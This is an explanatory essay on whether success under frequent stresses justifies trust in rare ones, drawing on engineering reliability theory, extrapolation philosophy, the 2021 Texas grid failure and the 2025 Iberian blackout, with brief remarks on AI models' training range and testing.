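# Inferring Reliability in Rare Events from Success Under Common Stress

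## From success under common stress to success in rare events

Power grids, banks, call centres and AI systems all face some demanding conditions that occur every day or every season, and others that occur once in decades or have never occurred. Operators and regulators can watch a system handle the frequent conditions many times, but they have no such record for the rare ones. They often infer that a system that copes well with the frequent conditions will also cope with the rare ones.

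A *common stress case* is a demanding condition, such as a rush hour or a summer peak, that recurs often enough for people to observe success in it many times. A *rare stress case* is one that a system has encountered rarely or never, so people cannot simply count its outcomes. The *common-to-rare inference* is the step from "the system copes with the common stress case" to "it will cope with the rare one".

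An invented call centre has forty agents on its Monday morning shift and receives about 300 six-minute calls an hour. For about 200 Mondays in a row, nobody has waited more than a few minutes. Would the centre cope with a morning of 900 calls an hour? Would it cope with a quiet night of 20 calls an hour, with three agents on duty and half its phone lines dead?

The 900-call morning differs from an ordinary Monday in *load*, the amount of a given demand on the system, while the night differs in *kind*, meaning which demand it is. The night's call volume is easy to handle, since three agents can take thirty an hour, but the exchange also has to move calls from dead lines to live ones, and somebody has to notice that something is wrong. A dead line is silent, so the queue display looks much as it does on a good night. No Monday has tested whether the exchange can reroute calls or whether anyone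 would notice the fault. Real emergencies can combine both differences, as when a storm cuts the lines and triples the calls.

### The argument and its two premises

Written out, the inference runs as follows.

Premise 1: The system has repeatedly succeeded in the common stress case.

Premise 2: The common and the rare stress case are alike in whatever decides success.

Conclusion: The system will succeed in the rare stress case.

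Premise 1 rests mostly on counting. The usual measure is the *probability of failure per demand*, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, such as a phone call. The IADC Lexicon's glossary entry *Random Failure* illustrates this with a die, which has a one in six chance of landing on two at each throw, however long it has lain on the table.

The figure depends on what the system has to deal with, in other words on its *operating conditions*: the mix of situations it meets in use, each with its frequency. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

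p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here x runs over all the demands the system may meet, P(x) is the share of demand x in the total, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The sum is the combined share of the demands on which the system fails. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the same quantity for AI models as the long-run share of wrong responses when inputs arrive as they do in use. The sum can change with the mix of demands even if the system stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user with nine questions from the easier set for every one from the harder set would get about 87% right answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

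Rare events barely change the same sum. Suppose the call centre mishandles one call in 1,000 on ordinary days and every call on dead-line nights, and that calls on such nights make up one in 100,000 of the total. Its overall failure rate is then 0.101% instead of 0.100%. An excellent figure for Premise 1 is thus compatible with failure every time in the rare case, so the inference depends mainly on Premise 2.

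Premise 2 does not require the two cases to be alike in every respect. Reiss (2017) counts a difference between two systems as important if it affects a feature responsible for the causal relation being studied. Digestion matters to claims about poisons, for example, and a country's monetary arrangements matter to claims about money and prices. For reliability, the relevant features are usually those that make up a *failure mechanism*, the chain of causes by which a system fails under a given stress. The entry *failure mechanism* (2015) in Electropedia, an international technical vocabulary, defines the term more briefly as a "process that leads to failure" and adds that the process may be physical, chemical or logical. On the 900-call morning, the mechanism is a queue that grows faster than the agents can clear it, while on the dead-line night it is a call that never reaches the queue.

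A good record can coexist with a false second premise, as in the hypothetical case of a temperature sensor in Ladkin's (2013) *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*. The sensor's software has run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. In the plants where it ran, the air is normally around 100°C and occasionally spikes to 500°C, after which the operators shut the plant down and the software restarts. A new customer's plant reaches the extreme conditions for a few hours every day and keeps running. The supplier has also had to fit new support chips, which raise more error signals in such an environment. The software has too little memory to log four simultaneous signals more than twice, so it crashes on the third occasion. In the old plants, the software always restarted before that could happen. In the new plant, the sensor fails about once every two weeks, while the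 permitted rate is about once in ten years.

Safety engineers therefore ask for evidence on both premises. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, allows some equipment into service because it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists recorded hours of use among the minimum requirements, and separately "evidence that the application is clearly comparable". Ladkin thinks the standard's wording for software, "sufficiently similar" use, is too loose, because an assessor could pass the sensor on the ground that both plants lay within its specification. Ladkin argues that a statistician would want the distribution of inputs to be identical. That is the right demand for carrying a failure rate over from one plant to another, but it would also rule out the common-to-rare inference, since a rare emergency by definition brings an unusual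 run of inputs. Anyone who draws that inference has to defend Premise 2 in some other way.

### Five defences and a related step

Five defences are available.

- The rare event is no harder than the common one, as a grid planner might have said before the Texas freeze of 2021 about a network that had met its summer peaks.
- The usual response will work again, because staff or software will do in the emergency what they do every day.
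- The record is so long that anything able to break the system would have turned up in it by now.
- One underlying ability, such as sound judgement or general intelligence, produces success in both cases.
- Failures follow a curve as the stress increases, and one can extend that curve beyond the stresses on record.

Extending the curve means reasoning about the *tail*, the part of a probability distribution containing its rarest and most extreme values. A chart of the call centre's hourly calls over ten years would show a hump at the ordinary numbers and a thin tail towards the record highs. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, provides methods for extending this tail beyond the largest observed value. The 900-call morning lies in the extended tail, but no extension of the chart can reach the dead-line night, because twenty calls an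 hour is ordinary for a night.

For an AI model, the inference also depends on the model's *training range*, the conditions represented in the data it learned from. An event that is rare in use can still fall inside this range, for instance if the developers added simulated examples. There is less evidence about how the model will perform outside the range. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites image classifiers that did worse on newly collected pictures, and adds that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty can also fail when conditions change. A model may therefore give no sign that it is operating outside its training range.

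Testing may give no sign either, because a rare sort of input can be missing from the test and then appear in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of this. If a share ε of inputs is of the rare sort, the test has m inputs, later use has N, and inputs arrive independently, the chance is (1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]. If one input in 100,000 is of the rare sort, the test has 10,000 inputs and later use has a million, the chance is about 90%.

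A related inference goes from handling each kind of case to handling many at once. The call centre deals well with billing disputes, reports of faults and distressed callers, so one expects it to manage when all these calls arrive in the same ten minutes, a rare combination of common cases. It may not manage, because the calls compete for the same agents. Less obviously, it may suffer a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail together because they share a flaw, a resource or a trigger. Suppose the centre uses two phone companies, each of which is down one night in a hundred. If the breakdowns were independent, both would be down one night in 10,000. If half of each company's breakdowns come from floods in a duct that carries both cables, both are down at least one night in 200. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy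 less effective.

### Ordinary induction and stress tests

Inferring a good 201st Monday from 200 good ones is ordinary induction over like cases, and it assumes little more than that Mondays will go on much as before. Extrapolation requires more. In *What’s (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) analyses it as an inference from evidence about one population to a conclusion about another, using assumptions about how the two are related, and background knowledge and further evidence to support those assumptions. Khosrowi writes about the effects of policies, but the analysis also fits here. The Mondays are the evidence, the dead-line night is the target, and Premise 2 is the assumption that needs support.

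One could try to extrapolate without the support. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel uses "simple induction" for the policy of carrying a result over unless there is a specific reason not to. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out the odd result that the less one knows about the two cases, the more freely one may extrapolate, because one is aware of fewer differences. Under this policy, a visitor who had never seen the call centre's wiring would be better placed to trust it on the dead-line night than the engineer who installed it.

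The manager could instead stress-test the rare case directly, by unplugging half the lines one night and watching what happens. This requires no inference from Mondays, but the drill must resemble a real outage. Zhao distinguishes fault-finding tests, which deliberately favour hard or suspicious cases, from acceptance tests, which treat the system as if it were already in service and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The drill is a fault-finding test. It can reveal that calls do not move over to the live lines, but it gives no estimate of how often lines go dead, and therefore no overall failure rate.

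### The extrapolator's circle

Often nobody can run the drill, because the rare event is too dangerous, too expensive or too poorly understood to stage. That is when people are most tempted to rely on the common record, and when Premise 2 is hardest to support. Knowing that a dead-line night is like a Monday in whatever decides success apparently requires knowing what decides success on a dead-line night. But anyone who knew that could predict the night directly, without the Mondays. Steel calls this the "extrapolator's circle". Steel's cases come largely from biology, where researchers study animals to learn about people. Critics of animal research had long made the same point, arguing that to show the rat is a good guide to humans, one must already know the answer for humans.

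Steel's proposed solution is called comparative process tracing. As Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) describe it in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, the researcher first works out the mechanism, stage by stage, in the case that can be studied, then compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ significantly. Late stages are especially useful, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes something later in the process. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. The first phase of metabolism is similar in rats, mice and humans, but in the second phase mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without giving people the poison.

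The same analysis applies to the call centre. A call arrives over a line, the exchange puts it in the queue, and an agent handles it. On the 900-call morning, the wait for an agent is the stage most likely to differ. Forty agents handling ten calls an hour each can answer 400, so the queue grows by 500 an hour and the centre fails. On the dead-line night, the difference is probably at the first stage, and the manager can unplug a single line on a Tuesday afternoon to see whether its calls move to other lines. Both checks need some knowledge of the rare case, but much less than a full account of it.

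Howick and colleagues deny that this escapes the circle. They argue that the evidence for humans resembling rats at the decisive stage came from research on human material, and that such research makes the rat study redundant. Khosrowi treats redundancy as a matter of degree, and suggests asking how much the conclusion would change if the original evidence had been different. If the Mondays had gone badly, the manager who unplugged the line would be just as sure that calls move over, but less sure that an agent would handle them properly on arrival. So the Monday record gives some reason to trust the centre on the night a line dies, but not to believe that calls will move over, which was the part in doubt. Redundancy matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the centre will cope, but it would be a mistake to attribute to the Mondays confidence that came from unplugging the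 line.

Another limit is that comparative process tracing, as Khosrowi notes, is meant for qualitative claims, such as the claim that a substance causes cancer in humans as well as rats. Claims about the size of an effect need stronger assumptions, and claims about reliability are nearly always of this kind. More agents shorten the queue on any morning, but showing that forty are too few for 900 calls required the figures for calls and agents.

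Howick and colleagues' more serious objection, at least for emergencies, is that one may not know where the differences are likely to be. An intervention can trigger a mechanism that nobody listed, and an assessor who compares only the listed stages will then find nothing wrong. In Ladkin's story, an assessor comparing the two plants would have looked closely at heat, humidity and caustic air. But the difference that mattered was that the old plants shut down after every spike, and nobody had realized that the shutdowns helped keep the sensor working.

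## The argument that the rare event is no harder

An assessor who cannot list every difference between two cases may hope to do without the list. If the rare event is milder than something the system already handles, the differences seem not to matter. A bridge that carries forty-tonne lorries every day should carry a twenty-tonne fire engine the first time one crosses it. The argument has three premises:

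- A single scale measures how hard each event is for the system.
- A system that passes at one level of the scale also passes at every lower level.
- The rare event stands no higher on the scale than a level the system already passes.

If all three are true, the system will cope, however strange the rare event may be in other ways.

The argument usually goes wrong in assuming a single scale of stress, because most systems face several stresses at once. Suppose that a grid has coped with electricity demand d and c degrees of frost. If more of either stress never helps, the grid will also cope wherever both numbers are the same or smaller. Its success doesn't show whether it will cope with a smaller d and a larger c. That combination is neither higher nor lower than the first, so a planner who calls it easier is considering only demand.

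### Texas in February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Demand usually peaks in summer, and on 12 August 2019 the grid met 74,820 MW, then a record. At 8 p.m. on 14 February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, demand reached 69,871 MW, a winter record but 7% below the summer one.

FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, jointly investigated what followed in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Shortly after midnight ERCOT declared an emergency, and at 1:20 a.m. it began cutting customers off. Power plants kept failing, and the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, dropped so far that operators had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically. Losing it could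 have blacked out the whole grid. From the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of the 17th, an average of 34,000 MW was out of service.

ERCOT's power cuts peaked at 20,000 MW. Two neighbouring grids hit by the same storm cut another 3,418 MW at their worst points, and the combined 23,418 MW was the largest controlled power cut in US history. Across the three grids, 1,045 generating units broke down, lost output or failed to start. In Texas, over 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days, and at least 210 people died.

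The argument from summer was nearly right about load. On the evening of 14 February the grid delivered 69,871 MW, as its performance in past summers gave reason to expect. The recorded peak understates what people wanted, because households without power are not counted in demand. FERC and NERC estimate that demand would have reached 76,819 MW on 15 February without the power cuts and other measures to reduce it, which is about 2,000 MW above the summer record.

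The 34,000 MW of outages mattered far more. Before the winter, ERCOT had counted on 82,513 MW of resources. Subtracting the outages leaves about 48,500 MW, less than the 57,699 MW of demand that ERCOT expected at the peak of a normal winter.

### How the cold disabled plants and gas supply together

Freezing accounted for 44.2% of the outages, reductions and failed starts across the three grids, and fuel problems, also caused by the cold, accounted for another 31.4%.

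In the northern United States, builders usually put boilers and turbines indoors, where waste heat keeps the equipment from freezing. Many southern plants stand in the open so that heat can escape. The open design that helps a Texas plant run in August therefore exposes its equipment to freezing in February. A planner who knew only that a plant ran well in extreme heat would, if anything, have had some reason to suspect that it was built in the open.

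Gas wells also bring up water, which freezes in the wellhead equipment in a hard frost. Some operators also shut their wells in advance to protect them. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half of January's average. At the same time, homes needed more gas for heating, and many power plants had bought their gas on contracts that did not guarantee delivery.

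Gas equipment also needs electricity. In its summary of the inquiry, FERC attributes 43.3% of the fall in gas production to freezing and weather, and 21.5% to power losses at wellheads and other gas facilities. Those power losses came from both fallen lines and rolling blackouts. ERCOT had to cut customers off to save the grid, but cuts that hit gas facilities reduced the fuel supply to plants that were still running. Texas could not import enough power to make up the shortfall, because its links to other grids can carry only 1,220 MW in total.

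No August afternoon brings any of this about. Wells do not freeze then, and hardly anyone is heating a house.

Ranking events by the gap between the demand for power and what plants can supply would put Uri far above any summer peak, and nobody would call it the easier event. But this scale doesn't rescue the argument, because it repeats the extrapolator's circle. To place an approaching storm on the scale, one has to know how many plants the storm will disable, which the argument was supposed to settle.

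ERCOT's planners relied on past winters rather than summers, basing their allowance for typical outages on the previous three. Their winter assessment also included a case with extreme demand of 67,208 MW and outages of 13,953 MW, which they put at the 95th percentile. That case still left 1,352 MW to spare. Past winters were the right kind of evidence, but the actual outages averaged nearly two and a half times the extreme allowance.

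The freezes of 1989 and 2011, when ERCOT had to cut customers off, were better evidence about how the grid would perform in February 2021 than any number of good summers. If a grid that withstands one stress should also withstand a milder one of the same kind, then a grid that fails in one freeze should fail in a worse one, unless somebody has fixed it in between. After 2011, regulators recommended protecting the equipment that had frozen. Many owners did not, and the same sorts of component, such as the thin sensing lines that carry pressure readings to a plant's instruments, froze again in 2021. FERC says that protecting four types of component could have reduced the outages in the ERCOT region by 67%.

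### Design ratings

A plant owner could have made a different version of the argument, using each unit's stated design temperature instead of its operating record. If a unit was rated to 10°F and the night's forecast was 15°F, the owner could have argued that the night would be no harder than the conditions the unit was designed for.

FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated limit. A unit may spend most of a storm above its limit, so most of its failures could happen there even if going below the limit made failure more likely. But half of the units that froze never went below their limit during the storm, so staying above it did not make a unit safe.

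The likely reason is that the limits referred to air temperature alone. Wind strips heat from boiler walls and steam pipes, and can freeze equipment that would not freeze in still air. Freezing rain blocks air inlets and coats turbine blades. A unit could therefore be well within its limit for one stress and still fail under another. The summer record was misleading for the same reason.

Declarations of readiness were hardly more reliable. About 82% of the companies that declared themselves ready for winter had at least one unit that broke down or lost output because of freezing. This is weaker evidence against the declarations than it seems, because a large company has many units and is counted even if only one of them fails.

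### When less stress is harder

The premise that a system that handles a heavy load will also handle a lighter one can also be false. A data centre's cooling plant has less heat to remove on a frosty night in late November than in July. But on 27 November 2025, cooling failed at the data centre near Chicago that houses the trading systems of CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges. CME halted trading for about ten hours. Staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before the frost.

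The plant had far less heat to remove that night than on any summer day. Summers had tested whether the plant was big enough, but the fault lay in the changeover to winter running, which is needed only because the weather is about to get colder. The changeover happens every year, so the relevant record was the plant's previous autumns, however few, and not the hot days when it had worked hardest.

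Power grids also have problems at low load, and the Iberian blackout of April 2025 began on a mild spring day with moderate demand. In a freeze, an idle plant may be at greater risk than one at full power, because running keeps a plant warm. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* cites a finding by the Electric Power Research Institute that sensing lines are prone to freeze during a cold start. An operator who keeps plants idle because demand is low could therefore make them less dependable when demand rises.

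A summer peak also lasts only a few hours, whereas Uri kept Texas below freezing for more than 100 hours in a row, according to ERCOT's *Weatherization* (2026). Power Magazine distinguishes between having enough power plants to meet the peak and having enough fuel and stored energy to keep them running for days. A grid can meet the peak on many summer afternoons without ever testing whether its fuel and stored energy would last that long.

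### Proof loading and accelerated life testing

Engineers use the same argument soundly in *proof loading*, which means testing equipment beyond its working load. An inspector hangs 125 tonnes from a crane rated for 100 tonnes and, if nothing bends or cracks, trusts the crane with 100. The test works even when nobody knows what flaws the equipment contains, which is the advantage claimed for the argument.

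The mathematics of cracks explains why. A brittle part breaks when the stress on it reaches roughly

σ = K / √(πa)

where a is the length of the crack and K is the toughness of the material. Suppose a part survives a test at 1.5 times its working stress. Any crack in it must be too short to break it at that stress. Since the critical length varies with 1/σ², a crack that could break the part at its working stress would have to be at least 2.25 times as long as any crack that could have survived the test. The inspector has not found the cracks, but has put an upper limit on all of them.

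All three premises hold here. Stress at a given point is a single measurable quantity, a crack that withstood a larger pull does not open under a smaller one, and a gauge shows which pull was larger. But the premises hold only while other things stay the same. Corrosion or repeated use can lengthen a crack after the test, and too great a test load can lengthen it during the test. Many steels also become less tough in the cold. A one-third drop in K removes the whole margin from the test, so a crack that just survived the test in summer can break the part under its ordinary load in winter.

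*Accelerated life testing* also goes from a harder condition to an easier one, but it measures how long a product lasts. A manufacturer runs electronic components at 125°C for 1,000 hours in order to learn how they will age over years at 55°C. If ageing comes from a chemical process that heat speeds up, the usual formula for how much faster it goes is

AF = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where E is the activation energy of the process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. For a process with E = 0.7 electronvolts, the factor is about 78, so the 1,000 hours stand for almost nine years of use. For one with E = 0.3 it is only about 6.5, and the same 1,000 hours stand for about nine months.

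A component may well contain both processes. If the test brings out the first and the manufacturer applies its factor to everything, a part that is supposed to last nine years may fail from the second process in two. In *Pitfalls of Accelerated Testing* (1998), the reliability statisticians William Meeker and Luis Escobar warn that a failure mode that heat speeds up strongly can mask another that dominates in ordinary use. They also warn that a supposedly harsher condition can slow a failure down. For example, heat may drive out the moisture that would have corroded the part.

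A good accelerated test therefore includes examining the failed parts to see whether they failed the way parts fail in service. If they did, the manufacturer can reasonably extrapolate the result to milder conditions. If they failed in some other way, such as by melting, the result is little evidence of how parts will hold up in those conditions.

### The Texas winters since Uri

The closest a power grid can come to a proof load for cold is surviving a storm worse than the one expected. Texas has been collecting evidence of this kind since 2021. The state now requires plants to prepare for cold, and ERCOT had carried out 4,588 inspections by April 2026. The rule sets its standard in wind chill averaged over three days, which corrects part of what was wrong with the old ratings. Plants in Lubbock, for example, must be ready to keep running at a wind chill of −17.6°F, and plants in Austin at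 8.4°F.

In *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop*, David Kezell (2026), who directs weatherization and inspection at ERCOT, compares Uri with six later storms. He gives each storm a severity score and the largest share of dispatchable capacity out of service at any one time. Dispatchable plants are plants operators can turn up on demand, mainly gas, coal and nuclear.

| Storm | Start | Severity score | Score relative to Uri | Peak share of capacity out |
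|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uri | February 2021 | 2,886.5 | 100% | 33.07% |
| Landon | February 2022 | 323.5 | 11% | 12.57% |
| Elliott | December 2022 | 763 | 26% | 18.63% |
| Heather | January 2024 | 1,200 | 42% | 10.52% |
| Enzo | January 2025 | 475 | 16% | 9.90% |
| Kingston | February 2025 | 466.5 | 16% | 7.74% |
| Fern | January 2026 | 722 | 25% | 7.07% |

This is much better evidence about a future freeze than summer peaks are, because it shows how plants perform in the cold. It also suggests real improvement. Heather was more severe than Elliott, yet the share of capacity out was little more than half as large. Fern scored nearly the same as Elliott, and its share was well under half of Elliott's. Landon, the mildest storm on the list, knocked out a larger share than any of the four storms since 2024. If the plants had not changed, the outages would probably have followed the severity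 scores more closely.

The scores are less reliable. In February, two months earlier, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), gave Fern 387 instead of 722, Enzo 209 instead of 475, and Kingston 186 instead of 466.5. The scores of the four older storms and all the outage shares were the same in both presentations. Neither explains the change or how ERCOT calculates the score. On the February figures, Fern was about half as severe as Elliott, so milder weather could account for some of the apparent progress between them. ERCOT's *Weatherization* document, dated the day after Kezell's presentation, describes Fern's outages as "very close to — or below" those of Elliott, which is hard to reconcile with outage shares of 7% for Fern and 19% for Elliott. The comparison between Elliott and Heather is firmer evidence that the plants got better, because it does not depend on the revised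 scores.

The argument that the rare event is no harder now has some force for a future storm no worse than Heather, but none for another Uri, because Heather, the worst storm since Uri, scored 1,200 against Uri's 2,886.5. If outages rose in proportion to the score, Heather's 10.5% would become about 25% in a storm like Uri, but if the new protection worked equally well at any severity, the figure would stay near 10.5%. The seven rows give no reason to prefer either estimate, and extending a curve to more than twice the severity of the worst storm since the repairs would require further statistical assumptions.

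ERCOT points out that two of the three storms with wind chills below 0°F, Elliott and Heather, came after Uri, and takes this to demonstrate that reliability in extreme cold has improved. But the lowest wind chill doesn't measure how long the cold lasted. ERCOT's comparison also plots the hours at or below freezing, and Uri and the 2011 storm, the two that led to controlled blackouts, stand out for combining long duration with deep cold. Texas RE, the regional body that monitors the grid's reliability, also credits the winter preparations in its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026), but calls the two storms of 2025 "admittedly milder" than Uri and Elliott.

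The shares also leave out wind, solar and batteries, which made up about half of the grid's installed capacity by 2025. Kezell rates icing and cold limits as a very high cause of outages among wind and solar plants during Fern. ERCOT (2026) places the greatest winter risk between 6 and 9 in both the morning and the evening, when demand is high and there is little or no sun. Demand has also grown. The all-time peak, set in August 2023, is 85,508 MW, and approved studies support more than 15,900 MW of new load, much of it from data centres. Even an exact repeat of Uri's weather would therefore hit a grid with different generation and demand.

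Ordinary reliability, meanwhile, has worsened. Texas RE reports that conventional plants' annual forced outage rate rose from 10.8% in 2024 to 12.7% in 2025, while the storms of early 2025 took out a smaller share of capacity than Heather had. One year's change may not mean much, but anyone who had judged the plants' readiness for cold by their everyday record would have concluded that it was getting worse.

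The Texas grid passed its most recent test, Winter Storm Fern, but the test was easier than the one operators had prepared for. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no energy emergency, no call for conservation and no systemwide outages in Texas. It attributes lower-than-forecast demand partly to cloud cover, which kept some areas warmer than expected, and partly to school and business closures. Kezell also describes a local transmission emergency of about 13 hours between San Antonio and Houston, after a large unit failed. ERCOT relieved the overloaded lines by running extra units.

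FERC and NERC concluded in September 2026 that the grid had performed strongly nationwide that winter, with no significant disruption of gas or electricity. Outages were about as large as those of January 2025 and smaller than those in earlier storms. The two bodies credited better preparation and the new cold-weather standards, but also emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made extra resources available. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, said several problems had brought the system "close to the edge".

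Federal rules still don't require plants to withstand the coldest weather they may face. According to Power Magazine, the current standard defines a unit's extreme cold temperature as the lowest 0.2 percentile of hourly winter temperatures since 2000. A winter has about 2,160 hours, so on average about four hours each winter are colder than that, and those hours tend to cluster in the worst storms. In Knoxville, Tennessee, Elliott brought about five hours below the local threshold and then, after a slight rise, another twenty. Freeze protection for gas equipment remains voluntary in most of North America.

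*Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, November 2026) reported that NERC considered most generators ready for extreme cold, but that Robb warned the grid still faced "serious reliability risks" in winter. Robb had told Congress in March that Fern was a near miss, and that the measures that got the grid through it might have had "far different results with a larger, longer, colder storm".

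## The argument that the usual response will work again

People may accept that a rare event is harder than anything on record and still trust the system to handle it. The usual response by its operators or software has worked every time, and the rare event calls for the same type of response, so people expect it to work again.

This reasoning depends on the usually unstated premise that the response helps in both the common and the rare case. Water puts out burning paper, so a household that has used it on several paper fires has a good record with fires. But water thrown on burning oil sinks, boils and sprays the oil around the kitchen, and a household practiced at throwing water will do this sooner.

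The usual response can fail in a rare event even if it has the same effect as before. Spain's 400 kV grid is allowed to run between 375 and 435 kV. An action that adds 8 kV moves a substation at 378 kV away from the lower limit, but pushes a substation at 430 kV over the upper one. A hundred successes at low voltage show that the action reliably adds 8 kV, so they are good evidence that it will do harm at high voltage.

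Something like this happened on 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power after operators and automatic equipment had used several standard responses.

### Why a lightly loaded line raises voltage

In an alternating-current grid, some power flows into the electric and magnetic fields around equipment and back out many times a second, without doing lasting work. Engineers call this *reactive power* and measure it in megavars (MVAr). By convention, capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

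A transmission line does both. Its electric field produces a nearly constant amount, while its magnetic field absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. The line's net production is roughly

Q = C − 3XI²

where C is what the electric field produces, X is the line's reactance in ohms, and I is the current in each of its three conductors. Take a line about 100 km long, with C = 60 MVAr and X = 30 ohms. At 1,000 amperes, when it carries about 690 MW, the magnetic field absorbs 90 MVAr, so the line as a whole absorbs 30. At 500 amperes the magnetic field absorbs only 22.5 MVAr, and the line produces 37.5.

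Suppose operators now connect an identical line beside the first, and the two share the original 1,000 amperes. Together they produce 75 MVAr, whereas the single line absorbed 30 MVAr. Demand and generation have not changed, but other equipment has to absorb an extra 105 MVAr to keep the voltage where it was.

Wind and solar plants in Spain made such changes harder to manage. Under the rules of the time, they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that when plants at a typical setting cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorb about 100 MVAr less reactive power.

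### The half-hour before the blackout

The day was a mild, sunny Monday, with demand far from any peak. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, puts mainland Spain's demand at about 25,000 MW. Spanish demand had ranged from 17,847 to 38,272 MW during 2024, according to Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout*. The mix of power plants was less typical, with only 11 large thermal units running at 12:30, fewer than on any other day in 2025. Large conventional units were the main equipment that automatically adjusted reactive power to hold the voltage.

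At 12:03, power flows and voltages across the peninsula began to swing about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, followed a protocol agreed with its French counterpart. It reconnected 400 kV lines, reduced exports to France, and switched a direct-current link with France to a fixed flow of 1,000 MW. A slower oscillation appeared at 12:19, and Red Eléctrica took similar measures.

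EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that operators cut power transfers between Spain and France during an oscillation in December 2016, and that later analysis led them to include the change to the direct-current link in the protocol. In a press release, Red Eléctrica (2025) called that change "highly effective" at damping oscillations over the years.

Reconnecting lines and cutting exports both reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage. Solar plants in the south made most of the export cut, so they also absorbed less reactive power. Some of the reconnected lines had been open to keep the voltage down, so a standard response to oscillations undid a standard response to high voltage. By Rouco's figures, about 35% of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain was disconnected at 9 a.m., mostly to limit voltage.

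The oscillations pulled voltages down, to 375 kV in places, so operators also switched off *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. This was the right response to low voltage, but it left less equipment in service to absorb the surplus once the oscillations died away.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) concludes that the measures damped the oscillations and "naturally" raised the voltage, which stayed within its operating range. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, is less sure that the measures damped the oscillations. It points out that the oscillations kept returning and estimates that damping during them was close to zero.

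Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review and commissioned the work that Rouco presents. Bialek reports that in April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings over alleged breaches by Red Eléctrica and by power companies. But Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) supports EPRI on one point. It says that the company's protocols "were effective on all occasions". Yet it traces the first oscillation to a probable control fault at a solar plant, and says that the oscillation stopped when the plant stabilized it. A response can thus be credited with a success when the trouble ended for another reason.

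The operators saw the voltage rising and began to reconnect reactors after 12:22. They also asked for a gas plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it could not be ready before 14:00. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand. At 12:32, according to ENTSO-E, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

During the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage on its lower-voltage side, although the 400 kV side was only at about 418 kV, well within limits. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer was still set to compensate for the earlier low voltage. Its disconnection removed 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of absorption, and the 400 kV side rose to 424 kV. About 19 seconds later, another 727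 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 MW elsewhere. Each loss raised the voltage further and helped set off the next, and by 12:33:24 the grid had collapsed.

Rouco estimates that, at 12:30, the south could have lost 1,268 MW of generation before the voltage at one 400 kV substation went out of control. If Red Eléctrica had reversed the line and reactor switching it had done since noon, the limit would have been 2,964 MW, more than the 2,010 MW in the three major losses. This switching was the standard response, and it had apparently used up the margin that the grid was about to need.

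The loss of that margin also depended on how many gas units were running. With five running in Andalusia, as there were two days later, the margin would have been 2,758 MW even after the switching. The calculation does not show how the oscillations would have developed if the operators had not responded to them.

### What load shedding did to the voltage

Grids have a last automatic defence against a shortage of power. If the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect customers in blocks until demand matches supply. Cutting customers off saved the Texas grid from total collapse in 2021. In Spain, the relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants when the frequency fell from 50 to 49.5 Hz, then more pumps, and then, starting at 49 Hz, other customers.

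Disconnecting customers helps stop the frequency from falling. It also raises the voltage, because their motors stop absorbing reactive power and the lines that supply them carry less load. In most power shortages the higher voltage is harmless or useful. On 17 December 2001, heavy demand lowered voltages across Spain and nearly caused a collapse, and load shedding helped by raising the voltage. Rouco contrasts that event with the 2025 blackout, when the voltage was already too high.

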